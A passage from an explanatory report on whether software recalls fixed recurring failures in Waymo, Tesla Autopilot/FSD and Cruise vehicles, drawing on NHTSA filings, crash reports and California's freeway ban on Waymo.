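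Waymo filed the new recall on 19 November and announced it the next day, together with a separate recall about officers directing traffic. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company said the closed-lane incidents arose from unusual circumstances in which a car "may enter and continue driving" in a closed lane. Several measures in the June remedy were meant for cars already inside a construction zone, but the phrase "continue driving" suggests that at least some cars still didn't respond properly once they were there.

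Recall 26E-086 covers 4,488 vehicles, 617 more than the June recall, and includes Waymo's sixth-generation system as well as the fifth. In June, Waymo left out vehicles that could not drive on freeways without a person. Waymo now also describes the problem more broadly, as closed freeway lanes instead of freeway construction zones.

In the school bus case, NHTSA reopened the old recall by starting a query. For closed freeway lanes, Waymo filed a second recall under a new number. The remedy for 26E-035 is recorded as having reached every car by 29 June. The two recalls count as two defects, but driving into closed freeway lanes is a single type of failure that returned.

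### The traffic break on Interstate 280

According to Groveman, another incident happened on 6 November. California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so that debris could be removed. In a traffic break, patrol cars slow or hold back all the traffic behind them to clear the road ahead. A driverless Waymo tried to get past.

*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to make it slow down. According to Rivers, the car also drove briefly on the shoulder. Freedom Bunker reported that the Highway Patrol said several officers had to block the car with their cruisers before it stayed back with the other traffic, and that the agency had no communication with Waymo about the incident.

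Waymo hasn't published a cause. The software may have treated the patrol cars as slow vehicles to overtake, or it may have recognised them as police but failed to detect that they were holding back all traffic. Either way, the June remedy was poorly suited to a traffic break. It improved the response to emergency vehicles when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, and a traffic break has no cones, work signs or construction zone. If the improvement was limited to those cases, it would not have applied on Interstate 280.

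This incident belongs with the others if the class covers driving into any part of a freeway that the authorities have closed to traffic, but not if it covers only construction zones. The broader class is probably closer to what people expect a driverless car to avoid. Waymo may have counted the incident among its eight entries, since that count runs to the same day.

### California's order

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in California, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" from repeated entries into zones where people were working. The DMV said the latest incidents had happened despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the 18 May incidents. The order became public on 17 November.

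The state had adopted the relevant rules less than seven months earlier, on 28 April. They allow the DMV to limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions when public safety requires it, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A background paper for a California State Assembly hearing (2026) described the changes as the most significant since the DMV first permitted driverless testing and deployment in 2018. The DMV could therefore bar Waymo from freeways while letting it continue to operate on city streets.

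Waymo went further than the order required and suspended freeway rides in all five markets that had them, which by then included Miami and Austin. It continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Potter reported that the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to accept because Waymo's own filings list 24 entries in seven months, and its cars did not use freeways for part of that time.

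The state's condition for lifting the order is stricter than the federal recall rules, which don't require proof that a remedy works. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* reports that the DMV wants evidence that the cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating domain before freeway service resumes. Because this condition concerns how the cars behave, Waymo can't meet it just by showing that it has corrected one mechanism. The DMV hasn't said publicly how much evidence will be enough.

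### Into the water

On 20 April 2026, the day Waymo's safety committee began discussing the Phoenix ramps, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, but it slowed down and drove in. The flood swept the car away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

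According to Waymo's description of the defect in recall 26E-026, a car "may slow but not stop" on a higher-speed road when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). The perception software was therefore working at least partly, and a repair would presumably change what the car does after it detects the water, such as by making it stop until it can establish the depth or find another route.

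On the day of the incident, Waymo first used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars out of more of the conditions in which they were likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. Waymo didn't specify the limits, but they could include pausing service in heavy rain or avoiding a low-lying road that often floods. All 3,791 recalled vehicles had this interim remedy that day.

The recall filing treats a restriction on operations as equivalent to a repair. Waymo defined the recalled product as its driving system "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026", and the recall's production dates end that day. A car that entered service on 21 April with the same response to water would fall outside the recall because it would operate under the new limits.

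CBS News reported that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its robotaxis were entering flooded streets. CBS News didn't give dates for the individual cars. But the only event in Waymo's 6 May filing took place in Texas, so the Georgia cars either entered the water after the interim remedy or were missing from the filing. The first explanation is much more likely because the pause came in May.

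It is unclear why the restriction didn't keep the cars out of the flooded streets. Waymo had aimed it at higher-speed roads, and the streets in Georgia may have had lower speed limits. The water may also have risen somewhere Waymo had not expected, or before its weather controls took effect. Pausing the whole service did not require Waymo to predict which streets would flood.

There is no sign of a final remedy. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter sent to Waymo on 11 May, marked the remedy as "not supplied" and required an amended report describing one. Waymo does not appear to have filed that report, though it may have improved the software since then without updating the filing.

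### What a restriction can do

Taking cars off all freeways prevents almost all entries into closed freeway lanes. It requires only a map of which roads are freeways, which the system already has, so nobody has to predict where crews will close lanes. But Waymo also gives up every freeway trip, including the vast majority that would have met no closure.

A narrower restriction disrupts service less than a complete stop, but Waymo has to predict which ramps will close or which roads will flood before the car arrives. Schedules help with planned roadworks, although crews can start late or close a different lane. Traffic breaks for debris are unscheduled and may begin within minutes of the first call. Rain forecasts help with floods, but a blocked drain can flood a road that no map marks as risky. The changes Waymo made after Phoenix, the weather limits of April, and the tighter operating domain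 of November were all narrower than a complete stop, and cars got into similar trouble after each one.

A missed forecast matters so much because keeping cars off the road on wet days doesn't change how their software behaves. If the software slows for floodwater and then drives into it, a car that is out when the forecast is wrong has no better protection than the software gave in San Antonio. An operator with a working repair can tolerate an imperfect forecast, because a car that meets floodwater will stop.

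A restriction also stops Waymo from collecting evidence about the software. The lack of entries into closed freeway lanes from May to July doesn't show whether the software improved, because the cars were not carrying passengers on freeways for most of that time. Testing with a specialist behind the wheel partly solves this problem, since the software still has to handle real cones and crews, and the specialist can take over before it makes a serious mistake. Waymo could collect the evidence California wants this way, provided it counts every time the car would have entered a closed lane without the specialist.

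Restrictions can also shift risk elsewhere. After Waymo stopped using freeways, the company said it was still serving over half a million trips a week on surface streets. Some trips that used to take the freeway now cover more miles among pedestrians, cyclists and school buses. Crashes at freeway speed are worse, so the restriction may well be worthwhile, but a count of closed-lane entries would miss the added risk on surface streets.

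Waymo's decision to pause freeway driving was probably easier because it could continue most of its business. It had opened freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). By contrast, the pause it refused in Austin would have stopped its service there during both rush hours.

California's April rules let local emergency officials send a company an electronic boundary around an active emergency. The company must then direct its cars to leave the area within two minutes and keep others out. This would let people who know about the hazard set the restriction, and a fire chief watching a street flood has better information than a weather model. But an officer already holding back traffic on Interstate 280 may not have time to draw a boundary, and the state is phasing in some of the rules over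 several months. Until such warnings are routine, a Waymo that meets an unexpected closure or flood must rely on its own software to stay out.

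## What happened after Tesla's driver-assistance recalls?

Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) are driver-assistance systems, so they need a driver to supervise them, unlike a Waymo, which has nobody at the wheel to stop it when it heads for a closed lane. In many Tesla crashes, the car makes a mistake and the driver fails to catch it. A type of failure can therefore include the driver's inattention, and a recall can try to change what the driver does without changing how the car drives.

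Tesla's Autopilot recall of December 2023 was mostly of that kind. Its FSD recalls of 2022 and 2023 changed how the car drives.

### Autopilot and stopped emergency vehicles

Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating eleven incidents involving stationary first-responder vehicles, such as police cars and fire engines, and Teslas with Autosteer engaged, according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023). About six weeks later Tesla sent out its update for detecting flashing emergency lights in low light, for which it filed no recall. The update changed the car itself, but it would not have helped with a fire engine in bright daylight or a lorry without flashing lights.

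NHTSA upgraded the investigation to EA22-002 in June 2022 and reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. The agency's closing report, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), excluded 489 of them, mostly because there was too little data, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was off. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. Thirteen of those crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

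The 211 crashes include the ones into emergency vehicles that started the investigation. But NHTSA's published counts combine these with crashes into lorries, cars and pedestrians, so nobody can tell from those counts whether the 2021 update reduced crashes into emergency vehicles.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard was visible before impact in the 109 frontal crashes with enough data to measure it. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. A car at 65 mph covers about 145 metres in five seconds. NHTSA also examined how drivers responded in 135 incidents and found that in 82 per cent of them, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

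These drivers had met Autopilot's requirements for attention at the time, so the car did not warn them. A driver can keep a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone.

NHTSA thought Autopilot's design made this worse. When a driver tried to adjust the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off. Other manufacturers' systems let the driver steer and then resumed automatically. The agency called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that would operate almost anywhere.

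### Five changes aimed at the driver

Tesla filed recall 23V-838 on 12 December 2023, for 2,031,220 cars. It described the defect as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" of Autosteer. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five parts of the remedy:

- an optional setting that starts Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk; with it on, a driver who overrides the steering by accident also switches off the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably
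- stricter attention checks when the car approaches traffic lights or stop signs away from highways
- closer monitoring of the driver just after Autopilot starts
- a one-week suspension from Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignore its warnings
- larger alerts, placed higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y.

None of the five helps the car recognise a stopped fire engine, so the same type of crash can still happen after such a remedy. Suppose Autopilot fails to react to a stopped vehicle 1,000 times in a year, and the car crashes the 20 times the driver is looking away. If better warnings halve how often drivers look away, there will be 10 crashes instead of 20. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but the car still fails 1,000 times. If people then drive twice as many miles on Autopilot, the number of crashes returns to 20.

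The main advantage of a software fix is that it changes every car in the same way. Warnings lose that advantage because two million drivers will respond to them differently. Some will look up, while others will learn to do just enough to silence the warning.

An attentive driver can respond to far more hazards than any single perception fix can address, braking for a fire engine, a turning lorry or a ladder in the road, as well as for hazards that Tesla's engineers never thought of. In March 2023 a Model Y on Autopilot in North Carolina hit a child getting off a school bus, and NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen both the bus and the child. A fix for flashing lights might or might not have worked in that case, but a driver watching the road would have had a good chance of avoiding the crash or making it less severe.

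### The recall query

On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed investigation EA22-002 and opened recall query RQ24-009 into the remedy, a software update. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) counts 20 crashes after the remedy, none with a reported injury. All three crash types from the earlier investigation happened again in cars that had the update.

| Crash type | Before the recall | Updated cars, to April 2024 | What more attention could do |
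|---|---|---|---|
| The car hits something in its path | 211 | 9 | Often prevent the crash, if the hazard is visible for several seconds |
| The car loses grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 6 | Little once the car slides, though a careful driver might have switched Autopilot off earlier |
| The driver switches off Autosteer without realising, and the car leaves its lane | 111 | 5 | Prevent it, if the driver notices within a few seconds |

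Crashes seem to have become less frequent after the recall. NHTSA's review of roughly the year to August 2023 contains 216 crashes of these three types, or about 17 a month. The count for the four and a half months after the recall is 20, or between four and five a month. But this later count was preliminary and included only cars that had already installed the update. Without those cars' mileage, the comparison is weak evidence of improvement.

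NHTSA had other reasons to doubt the remedy. Its testers covered the cabin camera in cars with and without the update and found no difference in when the warnings began, though the result might have been different with the camera uncovered. The single-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers who turned it on could turn it off again, even while driving.

Tesla had also changed part of the remedy after releasing it, adjusting the sensitivity and timing of the extra monitoring at the start of a trip on Autopilot. NHTSA listed this under "Remedy Permanence". Unlike a new bolt, a software remedy can change after it is installed, because the manufacturer can retune it in any later release.

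Tesla also released two updates outside the recall, one to reduce crashes from hydroplaning and one to reduce high-speed collisions in turn lanes. Warnings to the driver help least with hydroplaning crashes. NHTSA asked why Tesla had left both updates out of the recall. The updates also make the recall's effect harder to judge, because any fall in wet-road crashes since then may be due to the hydroplaning update instead.

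By the end of 2025 Tesla had remedied 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, nearly 99 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure counts the cars that received the software and doesn't measure how many drivers use the optional setting or watch the road more closely.

As of late 2026, two and a half years after opening the query, NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion on whether the remedy worked. It aims to complete such queries within eight months.

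### Disabling the rolling stop

FSD does more than Autopilot because it also handles junctions and turns on city streets. The first recalled fault was a function that Tesla had deliberately added to FSD in an October 2020 release. The function, called "rolling stop", let the car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for it, including that the driver had enabled the setting and that the car detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

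After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled FSD Beta's "rolling stop" function. Tesla knew of no collisions related to the function. It told owners in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* that later FSD Beta releases would not contain it either.

This is about as clean as a software fix can be, because engineers knew which function caused the behaviour and could switch it off without having to make a network better at recognising something. The fix guarantees less about the broader problem of cars not stopping properly at stop signs, which can also happen by mistake.

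### From four behaviours to a new investigation

On 25 January 2023, NHTSA told Tesla that it had concerns about FSD Beta in four situations and asked for a recall. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), filed on 15 February, covered 362,758 cars. Tesla knew of 18 warranty claims that might be related and of no injuries.

Tesla's *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10* describes changes to how the car handles yellow lights and speed zones. At a yellow light, the software would weigh how hard the car had to brake against how long it needed to clear the junction and how far across it would get before the light turned red. For speed zones, the car would respond earlier to the signs it detected, and the screen would highlight a set speed more than 50 per cent over the limit.

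The other two corrections fit the defects less well. NHTSA was concerned about how long the car seemed to stand still at stop signs, but Tesla changed how it slowed down as it approached them. Perhaps a smoother approach makes the stop easier to notice. NHTSA was also concerned about cars continuing straight on from a turn-only lane. Tesla's software would now treat this as a lane change and use the indicator to warn other drivers, but the car could still make the manoeuvre.

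In October 2025 NHTSA opened PE25-012, an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD. The investigation covered an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. The behaviours named in the successive documents only partly overlap.

| Behaviour | Recall 22V-037, January 2022 | Recall 23V-085, February 2023 | Investigation PE25-012, from October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | Rolling through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph | How long the car seems to stand still at certain junctions | Not named separately |
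| Traffic lights | Not named | Driving or turning through certain junctions late in a yellow light | Entering on red, failing to stay stopped on red, misreading the signal |
| Lanes at junctions | Not named | Continuing straight from certain turn-only lanes | Continuing straight from turn-only lanes; turning from through-lanes |
| Speed limits | Not named | Adjusting speed in certain variable speed zones | Not named separately |
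| Wrong side or direction | Not named | Not named | Entering opposing lanes; trying to turn the wrong way into a road |
| Railway crossings | Not named | Not named | Violating signals, signs or markings |

The failure most likely to have recurred is driving straight on from a turn-only lane, which appears in both 2023 and 2025. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) cites four crash reports from Tesla, six complaints and one media report on improper lane use. Those numbers also include cars that turned from a through-lane, so fewer cases may involve the 2023 behaviour. Because Tesla had promised only that the car would signal, some of these cars may have been doing what the remedy allowed.

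A car that misjudges a yellow light and enters the junction too late may still be crossing when the light turns red. But NHTSA wrote that in at least some of the 2025 incidents, the car had stopped completely and then driven into the junction. A better calculation for yellow lights couldn't have prevented those incidents. If the type of failure is defined as mishandling traffic lights, it continued after the recall, but at least some of the later incidents must have had a different mechanism from misjudging a yellow light.

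Tesla also rebuilt the software between the two documents. Version 12 of FSD, which reached customers in early 2024, replaced hand-written code for driving on city streets with a neural network trained on video clips. In 2023, Tesla had promised that all later releases with FSD Beta would include the recall remedy. Engineers can copy a hand-written rule about yellow lights into a new release, but they have to train a neural network of this kind to behave the same way and then test that it does. People outside Tesla cannot tell whether the 2023 corrections survived the change.

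Since the investigation opened, complaints have risen from 44 in October to 62 in December, and all reports together from 58 to 80, going by NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) understates the increase because it compares December's 62 complaints with October's 58 reports, which included 14 crash and media reports. Publicity about the investigation may have prompted some of the new complaints.

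Speed limits have also come up again, but so far only in an allegation about a different product. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition about Tesla's Robotaxis, which drive with an ADS. The petitioner supplied three links to videos, and in October 2026 NHTSA began evaluating whether to grant the request for an investigation.

### One junction in Joppa

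Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. After working with the state police and the Maryland Transportation Authority, NHTSA concluded that the problem "may be repeatable". It added that Tesla had since acted to address the problem there.

NHTSA did not describe the action. Tesla may have corrected its map of the junction, for example by changing which signal applies to which lane, or it may have trained the network on recordings made there. Only the retraining could help at a similar junction in Ohio.

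A repeatable failure is useful to engineers because they can drive through the same junction with the old software and the new, and check whether the car stays stopped at the red light. But a successful test would show only that the cars now handle the junction in Joppa. NHTSA knew of Tesla's action there when it opened an investigation into nearly 2.9 million cars, so it evidently did not think the local fix had solved the general problem.

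Tesla's answers to NHTSA's December letter could show which kind of fix it was. The agency asked for the version of the map data at each incident location and how the system resolves conflicts between the map and what its cameras detect. It also asked for every change related to the violations, with the expected and actual reduction in incidents. Ott reported that NHTSA had extended the deadline for the answers from 19 January to 23 February 2026. No outcome of the investigation appears to be public yet.

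### Tesla's answer, and the driver's few seconds

Tesla agreed to both 2023 recalls while "not concurring" with NHTSA's analysis. It called the February recall a precaution and said it had filed the December one to resolve the investigation. Both filings listed the cause of the defect as "not reported". Waymo's school-bus filing described a mechanism that outsiders could compare with later incidents, but for these Tesla recalls they can compare only the cars' behaviour.

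The company's broader defence, as Ott summarised it, is that it has repeatedly told drivers that the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must always be ready to intervene. This is a fair point when a hazard is visible for ten seconds, but much weaker when a car that has waited correctly at a red light suddenly pulls out into cross traffic. The driver has no reason to expect that, and may have a second or two to brake.

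NHTSA therefore made the driver's opportunity to react central to PE25-012. It is examining whether FSD's unexpected manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision", and it asked Tesla to assess for each crash whether an attentive driver could have intervened adequately. Some complainants said the car gave no warning of what it was about to do. If a manoeuvre leaves even an attentive driver no time to react, the remedy has to change how the car drives.

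Larger on-screen warnings don't help if the car can't detect when its cameras see poorly. In March 2026 NHTSA opened a separate engineering analysis, EA26-002, into FSD in poor visibility. The agency is assessing whether the system detects that its view has degraded and alerts the driver in time to respond, and how effective Tesla's updates to that function have been (NHTSA, 2026).

### What Tesla's crash rates can show

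Tesla publishes crash rates for driving with and without Autopilot, typically as miles driven per "pyrotechnic deployment", which means the firing of an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or the system that lifts the bonnet to protect a pedestrian. NHTSA found that airbags deployed in only 18 per cent of the crashes that American police recorded in 2021, so Tesla's figures leave out most minor crashes. They also miss some serious ones, because a car may have no mobile signal or the impact may damage its antenna. NHTSA's review found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's data link had not reported.

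The published rates can indicate whether severe crashes of all kinds are becoming more or less common per mile. They are poor evidence of whether Autopilot is safer than a person driving alone. Tesla designed Autosteer for controlled-access highways, which have no cross traffic and few pedestrians, so miles driven with it aren't directly comparable to miles driven without it. The rate also measures the car and its driver together. If FSD starts to run a red light and the driver brakes in time, the trip counts as crash-free.

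Crash rates are least useful for tracking a single type of failure. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 severe crashes in a year, 20 of them into stopped emergency vehicles. Preventing all 20 would lower the overall rate by 2 per cent, but a mild winter could do the same. An increase from 20 to 40 would be just as easy to miss. The rates also omit failures that don't cause a crash, such as when a car runs a red light without hitting anything.

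In its Autopilot recall query, NHTSA asked Tesla for more suitable data, including weekly mileage with Autopilot in use, separately for cars with and without the remedy, and the date, place and software version of each crash. With these data, it could compare the frontal crash rates of updated cars and cars still awaiting the update during the same weeks. The comparison could still be biased, because owners who install updates promptly may also be more careful drivers.

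## Which fixes appear to have held?

Reporters and regulators paid attention to Waymo's school-bus and freeway fixes because the cars failed again afterwards. When a fix works, there is nothing more to report, and NHTSA has no reason to open a recall query. The cases in the news therefore probably make software fixes look less effective than they are.

One way to correct for this is to look through the recalls for those with no known repeat of the failure. There are several, mostly over unusual, low-speed crashes that few people remember. But the lack of a known repeat can mean that the repair worked, that the cars have not met the situation since, or that the failure happened again and nobody reported it. In Cruise's case, it can also mean that the company had taken its driverless cars out of service.

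### Two cars and one badly towed pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight ahead in the shared center turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup was angled into the next lane, where a Waymo approaching from behind hit it with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

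A towed vehicle normally follows the truck in front, but the wheels at this pickup's trailing end were turned to one side, so it kept travelling at an angle across two lanes. Waymo's software wrongly predicted where it would go next. The company hasn't published the prediction, which may have been that the pickup would swing back into line behind the truck and soon clear the lane.

The second Waymo crashed a few minutes after the first while running the same software, a small counterexample to Musk's remark about all cars learning when one does. Waymo began installing a repair nine days later, on 20 December, and had updated all 444 affected cars by 12 January 2024. Its filing lists the cause of the defect as "not reported" and describes the remedy only as new software. The filing also dates the Safety Board's decision to 7 February 2023, which must be a misprint for 2024 because the crashes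 happened ten months after that date.

No similar collision has come to light since. NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires operators to report crashes, and Platform Aeronaut, a third-party site, republishes the reports. At least six later reports involve trailers or tow trucks. In *Report 30270-11852*, *Report 30270-12059* and *Report 30270-13794*, a tow truck was reversing near a stopped Waymo or squeezing past one. In *Report 30270-10274* and *Report 30270-15095*, a Waymo was steering round a stationary trailer. The collision in *Report 30270-9167*, from November 2024, is the most similar to the Phoenix crashes because a pickup was towing an enclosed trailer past the Waymo. But the Waymo's recorded speed was 0 mph, which suggests that the trailer hit the car.

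The strength of this evidence depends on how often the cars meet a vehicle towed at such an angle. Waymo (2024) reported more than 10 million driverless miles when it announced the recall, and NHTSA reported a total of more than 100 million for the system by July 2025. If the cars met such a tow once every 10 million miles, they would have met about nine more by that July, and nine encounters without a collision would be fairly good evidence that the repair worked.

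But that rate comes from a single pickup, since both Waymos hit the same one, and the true rate could easily be ten times lower. Waymo called its chance of meeting such a vehicle "exceptionally low". If so, the original crashes are less worrying, but almost three years without a repeat is also weaker evidence that the fix has held.

One related incident occurred on 13 May 2024, four months after every car had the repair, when somebody filmed a Waymo in Phoenix repeatedly leaving its lane as it followed a tree being towed. In its *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024), NHTSA added the video to an investigation. In a second letter three weeks later, *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), the agency asked how the system handles normally stationary objects that are moving, such as those on a trailer. Koopman told ABC15 that when a driverless car encounters something it has no example of,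 it "often has false confidence".

The December failure mechanism probably had not returned, because the car following the towed tree hit nothing and a tree has no axle that could be turned. Whether the same type of failure had returned depends on how that type is defined. Waymo limited the defect to towed vehicles at a persistent angle, while NHTSA described it more broadly as inaccurate prediction of a towed vehicle's movement. Under a still broader definition that includes any towed object, the fix lasted four months.

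### The pole in the alley

On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo in Phoenix pulled over in an alley to collect a passenger and drove into a wooden utility pole. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company listed four conditions that all had to be true for such a crash:

- the pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the surface the car could drive on
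- the perception software gave the pole a low "damage score"
- the pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over
- nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer away.

A damage score presumably estimates how bad it would be to hit an object, so the car could drive through a plastic bag without braking hard. A utility pole should get a very high score.

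The four conditions help explain why the fault had not shown up earlier. In Safe Autonomy's *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), Koopman bet that the car could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that pulling to the side exposed the problem. He also asked how a low damage score for utility poles could have gone unnoticed through peer review, simulation and road testing until a crash.

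Waymo fixed two of the four conditions. According to The Robot Report, new software installed between 29 May and 3 June corrected the error that led to the low score. A map update added hard road edges near poles, and all 672 cars were using it by 6 June. Either change alone might have prevented the crash, so a mistake in one would not necessarily cause another crash.

Almost two and a half years later, the crash reports include no second collision with a utility pole. That is encouraging, because driverless cars pull over many times a day and poles are common. However, we can't tell from the record how much each of the two repairs contributed. Where the map has a road edge, the car should keep away from the pole whatever the pole's damage score, so any remaining weakness in the perception software may not show up in crashes. That weakness would matter most at a new pole or in an alley where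 the map was wrong.

### Sixteen chains and gates, and then more chains

NHTSA was already investigating Waymo for hitting objects when the car struck the pole. It had opened the investigation, PE24016, eight days earlier because of 22 incidents, including 17 crashes, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024). In several of the crashes, cars hit gates or chains strung across their path.

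A chain across a car-park entrance is thin, with a lot of open space above and below it. Waymo later gave two possible reasons for these collisions: how its system detected the object and how it responded to the detection. As with the freeway lanes, each fault would need its own fix.

The figures in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) add up to 16 collisions. NHTSA had cited seven that happened between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo told the agency about nine more that happened between February and December 2024. Waymo said it had identified the problem and was already working on software updates before NHTSA began asking. It rolled out the last of these updates to all its cars between 7 November and 26 December 2024, so the car in the 11 December collision may still have had the old software.

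Waymo did not file the recall, which covered 1,212 vehicles, until May 2025. The company wrote that the new software had "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but did not say that it had ended them.

Waymo's software fix did not stop its cars from hitting chains. Every car in the following collisions had received the fix months earlier. In April 2025, a driverless Waymo turned into a Phoenix car park at 5 mph and hit a chain across the entrance, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11297* (2025). Waymo told NHTSA that its cars hit another chain in Tempe in May, two in Los Angeles in June and one in Austin in September (*Report 30270-10891*, *Report 30270-11193*, *Report 30270-11239* and *Report 30270-11805*, 2025).

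Two other collisions are borderline because the cars hit equipment that controls access, but not a closed gate. In Chandler, a Waymo drove through an open gateway and struck the gate's raised track with its underside, and the damage was bad enough that it needed a tow (*Report 30270-11174*, 2025). In Daly City, another Waymo hit a movable traffic barrier while turning in a car park (*Report 30270-12046*).

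NHTSA closed PE24016 in July 2025 without further action, citing its analysis of the available data and the recalls over the pole and the gates, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). Four of the five chain strikes had already happened, but the agency may not have known about all of them when it did its analysis. When an empty car hits a chain at 5 mph, there may be no witness to report it. Waymo learned of the damage to the Phoenix chain only on 26 June and reported it in July.

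The update probably helped. The 16 earlier collisions happened while Waymo's system drove fewer than 100 million miles, a rate of more than one for every six million miles or so. From the end of December 2024 to the end of September 2025, the fleet can't have driven much more than 80 million miles if its pace that autumn was two million a week. Five collisions over that distance is one for every 16 million miles.

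This comparison is rough. The fleet probably drove less than 80 million miles, and there may have been more than these five chain strikes, so the later rate may be higher. But the earlier rate is also an underestimate, because the system had not yet reached 100 million miles by the end of 2024. Waymo's description, "significantly reduced", is therefore plausible, but this type of failure has not been eliminated.

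Later counts will be harder to compare with earlier ones because in June 2025 NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting a crash from any physical contact to something closer to what the police would record. If minor chain strikes disappear from the record after that summer, the new threshold may be the reason. The agency also cautions in its *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* that the data may be incomplete or unverified.

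### Are a pole and a chain the same failure?

Waymo filed separate recalls for the pole and for the gates and chains, as if they were two defects. NHTSA investigated them together and defined the behaviour broadly. In its second letter, it asked about every case of "physically contacting a stationary object or vehicle" that could cause damage or injury. It was concerned that several incidents involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid", a description that fits both a utility pole and many chains.

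The verdict on the pole repair changes with the definition.

| How broadly we define the class | Known incidents after the pole repair of June 2024 | Did the repair hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pole while pulling over | None | Yes, for almost two and a half years |
| Hitting any pole or similar permanent object | None | Yes, for the same period |
| Hitting a fixed object the car should have avoided | At least one chain or gate in December 2024, then five chains in 2025 | No, it lasted six months at most |
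| Hitting any stationary object, including fallen ones | The same, plus at least nine fallen utility lines | No |

The fallen-line collisions in the last row run from January 2025 (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-9873*) to April 2026 (*Report 30270-14828*). The fastest impact was at 29 mph, in Phoenix (*Report 30270-11546*). In Atlanta, the car slowed and steered left in response to the line but still hit it, so the software had detected at least part of the hazard (*Report 30270-13256*). A person might also miss a thin cable hanging over the road, especially at night, which is a reason not to count these lines among the objects a car should have avoided.

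The narrow definition is better for judging the pole repair. Engineers who correct the score for poles and add road edges to a map have no reason to expect fewer chain strikes, so a later collision with a chain doesn't mean the repair failed. The broad definition is better for judging the car, because someone who wants to know whether a Waymo will drive into things doesn't care which recall covers the object.

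The distinction would matter less if both kinds of collision had the same cause. Waymo's description of the chain problem is vague enough that a low damage score could have caused some of the chain collisions, as it did the pole collision. Waymo has not said so, and a chain is also harder to detect than a pole.

Under the broadest definition, the two recalls covered only part of the problem. NHTSA had 367 reports when it closed the investigation, of which 109 involved crashes and one involved an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. The two recall filings describe 17 collisions in total. Some of the other reports may be duplicates or concern quite different behaviour, but the investigation also covered collisions with parked vehicles, which neither recall mentions.

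### Cruise's three repairs

Cruise filed recalls after three crashes in San Francisco. In June 2022, one of its driverless cars was turning left across oncoming traffic. Another car was approaching fast in the right-turn lane, and Cruise's software predicted that it would turn right, into the street the driverless car was about to enter. The driverless car braked hard mid-turn to avoid it. The other car went straight and hit the driverless car, and people in both vehicles were hurt. Cruise updated the prediction software in early July and later recalled 80 vehicles.

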